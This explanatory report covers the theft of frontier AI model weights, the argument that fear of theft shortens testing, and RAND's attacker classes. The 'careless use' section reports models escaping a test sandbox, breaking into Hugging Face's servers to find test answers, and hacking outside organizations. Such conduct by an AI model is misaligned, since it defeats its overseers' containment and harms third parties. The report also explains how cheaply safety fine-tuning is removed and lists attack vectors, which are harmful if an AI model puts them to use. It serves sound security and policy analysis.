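# Information security at frontier AI developers: model theft and the pressure to deploy early

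## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and why it matters

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Like other technology companies, they hold source code, customer data and research plans that a competitor or a spy might want. More unusually, their finished product is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot switch the copy off.

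Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission, whether by an outsider, an employee or a supplier. It matters for safety as well as business, because most of the measures that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon work only while the developer controls the model. Fear of theft may also push a developer to cut its testing short.

### How a model is made, and where its weights sit

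Current models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse dangerous requests.

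Post-training adjusts the same weights further, using much less computing power. Developers train the model on selected examples (fine-tuning) and reward good outputs while penalizing bad ones (reinforcement learning). They alternate training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful questions and answers. Finally, they may release the model to the public. They can also use it for their own coding and research, and this internal deployment may begin long before any customer has access.

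The number of copies of the weights grows as a model is developed and released. Training software saves snapshots at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work, and a snapshot from late in pre-training is already a capable model. Post-training adds more versions. Testers need copies on their own machines, and after release the weights are on every group of servers that runs the model for customers, often in data centers that belong to cloud companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as in effect a single computer file somewhere at the developer, which is a fair description of the object but not of how many copies exist by release day.

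The systems around those copies matter too. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says a developer has to guard staff computers, email and chat, code repositories, the machines that gather training data, customer-facing servers, and the outside software they all depend on. Most of these systems hold no weights, but an intruder who gets into one may find a path to another that does.

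### Why a thief would want them

Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the weights are the product of that spending. Running the model costs far less. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the researcher who led a study of weight security at RAND, an American research institute. Nevo cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and a running cost of less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are old, and training costs have risen a good deal since. The weights are attractive to steal because running a model costs so much less than training it.

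To use stolen weights, a thief also needs chips to run the model, some skill in machine learning, and knowledge of the architecture, meaning how the layers fit together, which the weights do not always fully reveal. Nevo called these needs "fairly small potatoes" next to the work of producing the weights. That seems right for someone who wants answers to a few hundred dangerous questions, but less obviously right for someone who wants thousands of copies working around the clock, since that takes a data center. Hardware probably limits a criminal gang's use of a stolen frontier model far more than a large state's.

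### Misuse once the safeguards are gone

Some of a developer's safeguards, such as filters, account monitoring and bans for abusers, rely on software that runs alongside the model, and a thief can leave that software out. But post-training builds the tendency to refuse harmful requests into the weights, so a stolen copy has it too. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the tendency is to remove.

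Removing a model's safety training has turned out to be easy. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to a 70-billion-weight model that Meta had released for download. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. Where a layer of the network computes *h* = *Wx*, with *W* a large matrix of weights and *x* the input, the modified layer computes *h* = *Wx* + *BAx*. The matrices *B* and *A* are thin and contain far fewer numbers than *W*, so training them takes little computing. The researchers trained the addition on harmful instructions paired with answers that complied. This required one graphics chip and cost less than $200, including the cost of generating the examples.

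The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful prompts, and the altered one refused 5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 0.62 to 0.63, so removing the refusals did no visible damage to the model's abilities. The price of removing them then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) did it to the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's next model in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

Since then, many researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this treatment. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands thousands of hostile training examples or more, but when other teams attack the same defenses, the best hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. An attacker might overcome even a defense that lasted thousands of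 steps in minutes, for tens of dollars. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites leading methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, since fine-tuning then has much less to unlock. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering out text about biological hazards made one model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as defenses added after training did. But Casper and colleagues note that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper along with the question. They also leave open whether filtering can help with hacking, where attack and defense require closely related skills. A developer that wants its model to find security flaws for defenders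 has to leave that ability in, so anyone who steals the model gets it too.

Nearly all of these experiments used open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Those developers choose which model to release and when, and can first test it on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. Stolen weights come from models that the developer meant to keep closed. These models are more capable on average, and the public may never learn that a stolen copy is in use.

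Open models somewhat weaken the case for alarm. Bengio and colleagues put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed ones, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 entries on the hosting site Hugging Face under "abliterated", the usual word for a model with its refusals removed. If open models keep up that pace, someone who steals a released model to misuse it gets about a year's head start over someone who waits for a free equivalent. How much harm that does depends on what the model can do and how defenders would have used the year. Nevo worries about a model that can do "something terrible", and such a model would stay dangerous even after better ones appeared.

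### Careless use of an unsafe model

A thief could also cause harm without intending any. Developers do not fully trust their most capable models, and their plans for using them rely on precautions such as restricted access and monitoring. Ladish argued that someone who steals a model under pressure to catch up is unlikely to take the same care, and may rush to make it more powerful.

When Ladish gave the talk in February 2024, this was mostly speculation about future systems. Events in 2026 made it more concrete. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes an OpenAI test of several models' hacking ability that July. The models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the test answers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar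 admissions from Anthropic, Meta and Google over the following two months. Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had hacked three organizations only after reviewing 141,000 test runs.

These tests were unusual, and OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore weak evidence of how the same models behave in an ordinary office. It is better evidence of how a stolen copy would behave, because a thief would probably remove the refusals and might well use the model for hacking. A thief would also have less reason than Anthropic to keep 141,000 records and read through them.

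### The developer's lead, and the models nobody outside has seen

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model independently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Theft could erase such a short lead in a day, which is why it matters to the argument about early deployment.

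Stealing a model's weights would not necessarily erase the developer's lead for good, because the thief gets one model without the methods and research staff that produce the next. Nevo accepted that a stolen model loses value in a contest between countries as newer ones appear, though he thought the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The effect lasts longer if the stolen model can do AI research, or if the thief uses its outputs to train smaller and cheaper models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that Chinese companies could train models on stolen models' outputs to get around American limits on chip exports.

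According to the same piece, developers' public models are less valuable to steal than the stronger ones they keep internal, some of which are awaiting release and some of which were built to speed up AI research. Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI said that one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased and more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards and restricted its own staff's use of another while tests continued.

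A thief who stole a model like these would have one that its developer considered unready. The gap between these models and open models is wider, so the comparison is less reassuring here. Testing can also produce versions with weakened refusals, as OpenAI's did. If the developer weakens them in the weights and not in the surrounding software, a thief doesn't even need to spend the $200 on fine-tuning. Governments might not understand what had been stolen, since outsiders know little about the models that developers use only internally.

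### Who might take them

RAND ranks attackers in five classes by skill and resources, but the kind of attacker matters as much as the rank, because different kinds would want the weights for different purposes.

Criminal groups mostly want money. According to Nevo, a large one can put dozens of people and up to $1 million into an attack. It could demand a ransom for not publishing the weights, sell them, or run the model for fraud and hacking if it can find the hardware. Such groups do not always need advanced tools. Ladish cites Lapsus$, a loose group that in 2022 got into the chip designer Nvidia by tricking people and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords.

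Insiders already have access that an outsider would have to gain. They can publish the weights out of conviction, sell them, or hand them over under blackmail. Nevo gave the hypothetical example of a chief executive who is 98% sure that each of 50 employees who can read the weights won't leak them. If the employees' choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. With 5 such employees, it is about 90%. The 2% chance that an employee leaks is invented and may be far too high, but the risk still rises with the number of people who have access.

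A rival company has the staff and chips to make full use of a stolen model, but it cannot freely reveal that it has one. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, so a company that published a lightly altered copy would run a real risk of exposure. It would be safer to study the stolen model's design privately or use it to generate training data for the company's own models.

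States have the most resources for stealing models and the widest range of uses for them. Nevo estimated that a routine operation by a capable state would involve hundreds of people and up to $10 million, and a top-priority one perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion. According to The Cipher Brief, China would probably use stolen models in military systems, in its own AI research and to find unknown software flaws. A state can also shield its hackers from prosecution, and it may have the data centers to run the models they steal.

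### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true of frontier models in early December 2026. The Reuters journalist Alper wrote in late 2026, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. When Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, partly to protect its weights better, he said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

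Someone with access to Meta's first Llama model leaked it online in 2023, when Meta was giving the weights to almost any researcher who asked. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a model named Miqu by uploading it. Nevo regarded neither leak as a serious security failure, since neither company had guarded its model closely.

This record is reassuring only to the extent that thefts become known. A theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. Ladish compared leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency with public disclosures and concluded that most attacks by states are never detected. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the attackers used a routine software update to plant hidden access in 18,000 organizations, and were inside their chosen targets for about 14 months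 before anyone noticed. Companies that discover a breach often play it down.

Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the public record, that a theft has happened, and *d* the probability that the public would know of it if it had. If no theft is publicly known, the probability that one has happened is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 20%. If nine in ten thefts would become public, that probability falls to about 2%. If only one in ten would, it falls to about 18%. Thefts by criminals who want a ransom, or by activists who publish what they take, are probably close to the first case, while a theft by an intelligence service is close to the second.

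The developers may have records of failed attempts, which would be more informative than an absence of reports. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' China committee, has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. Alper reported that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

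## The argument that fear of theft shortens testing

A company that expects thieves to copy its best product has a reason to sell it soon. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 paper by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, applies a version of this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Ladish then worked on security at Anthropic, and Heim on policy at the research institute GovAI. They expected fierce competition to build AGI, with states taking part, so they thought skilled hackers would probably try to break into the organizations building it, or into their suppliers, to catch up.

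They argued that better security would make it harder for careless or uncooperative groups to get AGI and would ease the competitive pressure on the organizations developing it. They explained at length why careless groups would try to steal the technology and why stopping them would be hard, but they covered the easing of competitive pressure in only a few words.

Later writers supplied more of the reasoning. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined China stealing a model that can do AI research by itself, just as the United States was about to put it to work. The American lead would vanish, China might race ahead without safety precautions, and American developers would have to race too. He wrote that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months leaves none. AI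 Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* similarly argues that if thieves can immediately take a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the company that developed it cannot give safety much priority without losing the race.

Aschenbrenner assumed a lead of one to two years, but Amodei now puts the usual limit at 6 to 12 months. If Amodei is right, theft would erase a smaller lead than Aschenbrenner assumed, and developers have less time to spend on safety even if nobody steals anything.

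These writers mostly describe what happens after a theft. A developer that only fears one may also hurry, and the case for this runs as follows:

1. Testing takes time. Each extra month finds and fixes more dangerous behavior, though less than the month before.
2. A thief who takes the weights during that time costs the developer some or all of its lead.
3. Deploying the model brings in money, customers and influence that a later theft cannot take back.
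4. The more likely a theft is in any month, therefore, the more a month of testing costs, and the sooner a developer that weighs this cost against the risk of an accident will stop testing and deploy.

Some theory supports the claim about testing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats a set of tests as a search for the highest level of danger a model can reach. The result is a lower bound, because the model may be more dangerous than any test has shown. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *g* per unit of severity, they catch a model that has passed a danger threshold by a distance *d* with probability 1 − exp(−*gd*). A model only just past the threshold will probably go undetected. If *g* grows in proportion to the months spent on testing, the chance of missing the danger falls exponentially with time, quickly at first and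 more slowly later.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *x*, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

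A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety, so a team gains little by skimping when µ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. On the other hand, the team might have won anyway, with probability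 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Gain and loss balance when

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

When each team knows only its own capability, a similar calculation gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins. If its lead over the runner-up is Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*), because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when µ = 2.

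| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

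Knowledge also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity and µ are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

The model leaves out theft, but it is easy to add. A rival that copies the leader's AI closes the gap, so Δ falls to zero and the leader's safety falls with it. A thief from outside the race becomes an additional team. But the possibility of theft also lowers the stakes, *e*, because a loser who can steal the winner's AI loses less. Good security therefore raises both Δ and *e*. The leader's safety is Δ divided by *e*, so if security doubles the lead, the leader becomes more careful only if the stakes less than double. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about which of the two grows faster.

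*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a different kind of race, in which developers choose safe or unsafe work and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Let unsafe work be *v* times as fast as safe work, and let *p* be the chance that an unsafe winner loses everything in a disaster. When the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, developers as a group do better with safe work if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, but copying leads them to safe work only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe work is 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At any risk in between, developers end up working unsafely, although all of them would be better off if they all worked safely. The paper studies, as a remedy, a voluntary pledge with penalties for those who sign and then cheat, but a thief who works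 in secret has no reason to sign it.

### A worked example

Neither race includes a decision about how long to test. A simple calculation can supply one. The formula and numbers here are an illustration, invented to show how the argument works, and they estimate nothing about any real developer. Suppose a developer tests a new model for *t* months before deploying it, and expects this to cost

(*c* + *hL*)*t* + *rD* exp(−*kt*).

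Here *h* is the monthly chance of theft, *L* is the extra loss if the theft comes before deployment, and *c* is the other costs of a month's delay, such as sales lost to competitors. Without testing, the model would have a chance *r* of causing an accident with damage *D*, and testing reduces this risk exponentially at rate *k*. The exponential is a common choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a two-player race to AGI, uses the same curve for how safety improves over time.

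The first part of the cost grows with every month and the second part shrinks. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

*c* + *hL* = *krD* exp(−*kt*), so *t* = (1/*k*) ln[*krD*/(*c* + *hL*)].

The developer tests until another month would cost more than the reduction in accident risk is worth. At that point, the remaining risk, *r* exp(−*kt*), equals (*c* + *hL*)/(*kD*).

Let *c* = 1, *L* = 20, *r* = 0.2, *D* = 100 and *k* = 0.5, so *krD* = 10. If the chance of theft is 0.2 a month, each month of testing costs 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. The best *t* is 2 ln(10/5), or about 1.4 months, and the remaining risk is 5/50 = 10%. If better security cuts the monthly chance of theft to 0.02, each month of testing costs 1.4. The best *t* rises to 2 ln(10/1.4), or about 3.9 months, and the remaining risk drops to 2.8%. If the monthly chance of theft is 0.45 or more, the developer would not test at all.

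These results depend heavily on *L*, and also on *c*. If the loss from a theft before deployment is only 5 greater than from a theft afterwards, the same improvement in security lengthens testing from 3.2 to 4.4 months and lowers the remaining risk from 4% to 2.2%. If losses to ordinary competition are 8 a month instead of 1, better security lengthens testing from nothing to about ten days, and the remaining risk is still close to 17%. So the argument is strongest for a developer that would lose much more from a theft before deployment than after it, and that loses little to ordinary competition.

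The formula is crude in other ways. It treats *h* times *t* as the chance of theft, which slightly overstates it over several months. It also leaves out any harm a thief might do with an untested model, and it counts damage to the public only as far as the developer cares about it.

### People in a race

All this assumes that developers make calculated decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

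In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 against an opponent who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they tied.

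Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback that would make a winner lose everything, including points from earlier rounds. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Altogether, 340 people finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

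Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's taste for gambling, measured separately, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They later added the group with a 10% maximum, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, and searched the results for other patterns.

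Imitation was the clearest of these. A participant who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race had about 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a participant was behind. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 limit, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis ignores what participants did in the first round. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind seem, if anything, to have been slightly less likely to repeat it than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading cause and effect into them.

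The result on imitation matters more for the argument about theft. A thief who deploys a stolen model without testing it is in effect an opponent who has just played Unsafe, and the developer may be tempted to do the same. But the players were online volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, who had no regulators or reputations to worry about and risked only their own winnings by playing Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models into the same game and found that their policies were more extreme than people's, which is weak evidence of how a company's board would act.

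### When developers have cut testing short

There is good evidence that testing periods have shrunk. Swan reports in *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* that eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing described the change to the Financial Times. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a 2025 model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are," according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*. Testers also worried that OpenAI sometimes tested less advanced versions of models than the ones it released.

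By July 2026, the pattern had spread beyond one model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks, and that they often shared a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Harder tests had also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that to run one hacking test responsibly, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said testing windows were short because developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

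The reason in these accounts is ordinary competition, along with the cost of computing. Swan writes of an arms race between developers, and Axios of a race to get models to market. No developer appears to have said publicly that it tested less because it feared theft. OpenAI's reaction to the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 perhaps comes closest, but OpenAI was worried about copying through the public interface. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 suggests the opposite, since the company gave better protection of its weights as one reason to wait.

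The lack of examples is only weak evidence against the argument, because a developer would be unlikely to announce that it had rushed a release for fear of theft. Still, competition alone was enough to cut testing from months to days. In the worked example, *c* may be much larger than *hL*, in which case better security would lengthen testing only a little.

### Whether deployment protects anything

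The weakest step in the argument is the claim that deploying first protects a model's value. Thieves can also steal the weights of a deployed model, perhaps more easily, because release puts copies on many more servers. A developer that cares only about staying ahead of China gains nothing by releasing a model a month sooner.

Deployment does secure some benefits, since customers pay from the first day and those who build products on the model may stay even if a copy turns up elsewhere. *L* could therefore be substantial for a commercial product, but it is probably small for a model whose value lies in military use or AI research.

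A developer can also get value from a model without releasing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is useful but not enough, and that developers need to test for dangerous abilities earlier and pay attention to security throughout development. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, has likewise said that public release is no longer the important barrier.

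If a model can start work on its developer's own research as soon as training ends, the developer can benefit from it while still ahead of competitors. Fear of theft would then mostly shorten the testing before internal deployment. Outsiders rarely see that testing, so they would have trouble noticing if it got shorter.

### Whether secure weights would speed up the race

If anyone could steal any model as soon as it existed, nobody would profit from training one, and few would fund it. Jordan, in *Hot Take*, therefore argues that securing developers could make things worse, because each improvement in security makes investing and racing more attractive. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* applies the idea to states. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner's advantage soon ends. Securing the weights makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so each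 side tries harder to win. This corresponds to the rise in *e* in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Jordan also noticed a problem with the reasoning. If it were right, nobody would invest much in AGI while security is weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build it. Either investors don't expect theft or they think it would cost them little. The second is plausible because a thief could hardly sell a stolen model openly to OpenAI's customers. In both cases, the risk of theft is not holding investment back much now, so removing it should not add much.

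The objection may be stronger when applied to governments, because a state deciding whether to pay for a crash program would care a great deal about whether it could keep the result to itself. Jordan leaves misuse by criminals or terrorists out of the comparison, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about such misuse.

Aschenbrenner hopes that a secure lead would allow more time for safety, but the leader could instead use that time to get further ahead or to dominate its rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider an American government project to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They expect that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

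Security gives a careful leading developer time that it would not otherwise have, but making a careless one use that time well requires something else, such as a law or an agreement with penalties. The worry about dominance also depends on the size of the lead. Several American developers are a few months apart, so none would come to dominate the others just by protecting its weights from theft, though a country that was years ahead might come to dominate others that way.

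### Secrecy between states

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue against trying to protect weights from the most powerful states. In their view, a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage in AI will sabotage the rival's project. It might begin by spying on the staff's messages, then steal weights or quietly spoil a training run, then openly attack data centers through their computers or power supply, and finally bomb them. Since each side knows this, neither dares to try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

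Such a standoff works only if both sides stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this for nuclear weapons in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify AI projects.

They also doubt that AI companies can secure their models against a superpower without unacceptable sacrifices. It could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign talent. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. They still favor protecting weights against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who want to publish them, because nobody can take published weights back.

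This is in tension with the finding that a race is safer when teams know less about their rivals. But that finding comes from a model in which teams know the odds exactly and respond to them calmly. A government that cannot see into a rival's project may assume the worst and hurry, in which case secrecy would cause the rush that security is supposed to prevent.

But securing the weights does not have to hide the project. Satellites can spot large data centers, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves propose inspections, including some by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. A state could learn how far a rival had got without a copy of the rival's model.

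Sabotage is harder to reconcile with security, because an intruder who can copy weights can often corrupt them too, and a defense that stops the copying will usually stop the corruption. A developer that made its weights safe from Chinese intelligence would also prevent much of the quiet sabotage on which the standoff relies, leaving mainly overt attacks and bombing. Anyone who thinks the standoff keeps the peace therefore has a reason to oppose the strongest security, but little would be lost by giving up the standoff if it would fail anyway, perhaps because a state would notice a rival's progress too late or misjudge how close it was. The case for keeping criminals and terrorists out is the same on either view.

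### The price of security

Security could also slow down the work it is meant to protect. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, strict protection would make researchers wait longer for results, discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and see less of what other teams had found. They might not be able to take much data out of an experiment, in case it revealed information about the weights. That would make it especially hard to study the internal workings of models, which is part of how safety researchers hope to monitor models.

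A developer that accepted these burdens alone would fall behind the others. AI Lab Watch thinks this is why no company plans to adopt the strongest protection, which would probably take a couple of years to set up even if rushed. Companies also have no good way to prove to each other how secure they are, so each can suspect the others of neglecting security. Aschenbrenner calls this situation a tragedy of the commons. He argues that although a 10% slowdown might hurt one developer, the country is better off with research at 90% speed that it can keep than with full-speed research that others immediately steal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may also lack the resources or information to protect themselves adequately.

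The worked example gives a rough sense of how much security can slow a developer before the argument fails. Suppose security cuts the monthly chance of theft from 0.2 to 0.02 but also halves *k*, the speed at which testing removes risk. The developer then tests for about 5.1 months, and the remaining risk is 5.6%, still well below the original 10%. Suppose instead that rivals who skip the security gain so much ground that the business lost per month of testing rises from 1 to 4.6. The developer is then back to 1.4 months of testing and a 10% risk, and must also pay for the security.

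## RAND's five security levels for model weights

Whether a security measure is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of theft, which depends on the attacker. A measure that keeps out a hobbyist may not slow an intelligence service at all. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) introduced a common scale with five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each. Developers' policies and some laws now use its terms.

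The report covers only the theft of weights, though RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the approach to research methods. Weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture because they can fill terabytes of storage and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember.

### Attackers and attack vectors

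RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier developers and 6 national security officials. Drawing on these interviews and published sources, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing it, using attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated data or networks, gaining physical entry, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

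The list includes an attack vector if the researchers found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The vectors range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The first columns of the table define them. The last two columns, counted from RAND's scores, show the number of vectors, out of 38, for which an attacker at each level has more than a 20% or more than an 80% chance of success.

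| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Over 20% | Over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2: professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | 29 | 2 |
| OC4: routine operation by a leading state | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | 37 | 9 |
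| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | 38 | 20 |

RAND defines the attacker classes by more than people and money. OC4 attackers also have legal cover and can intercept communications, and OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access. RAND grouped them because strong defenses against the two cost about the same.

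RAND estimated that OC3 attackers, such as crime syndicates, have at most a 20% chance of succeeding with nine attack vectors that are more feasible for states (RAND puts the number at eight in its text). One of these vectors is getting an agent hired by the developer. RAND gave a crime syndicate up to a 20% chance of doing this, a routine state operation 40–60%, and a top-priority state operation more than 80%.

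### How likely each attack is to work

RAND scored every pairing of vector and attacker from 1 to 5 by its chance of success. A 1 means up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. The next table gives the chances for social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and for getting into an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside).

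| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

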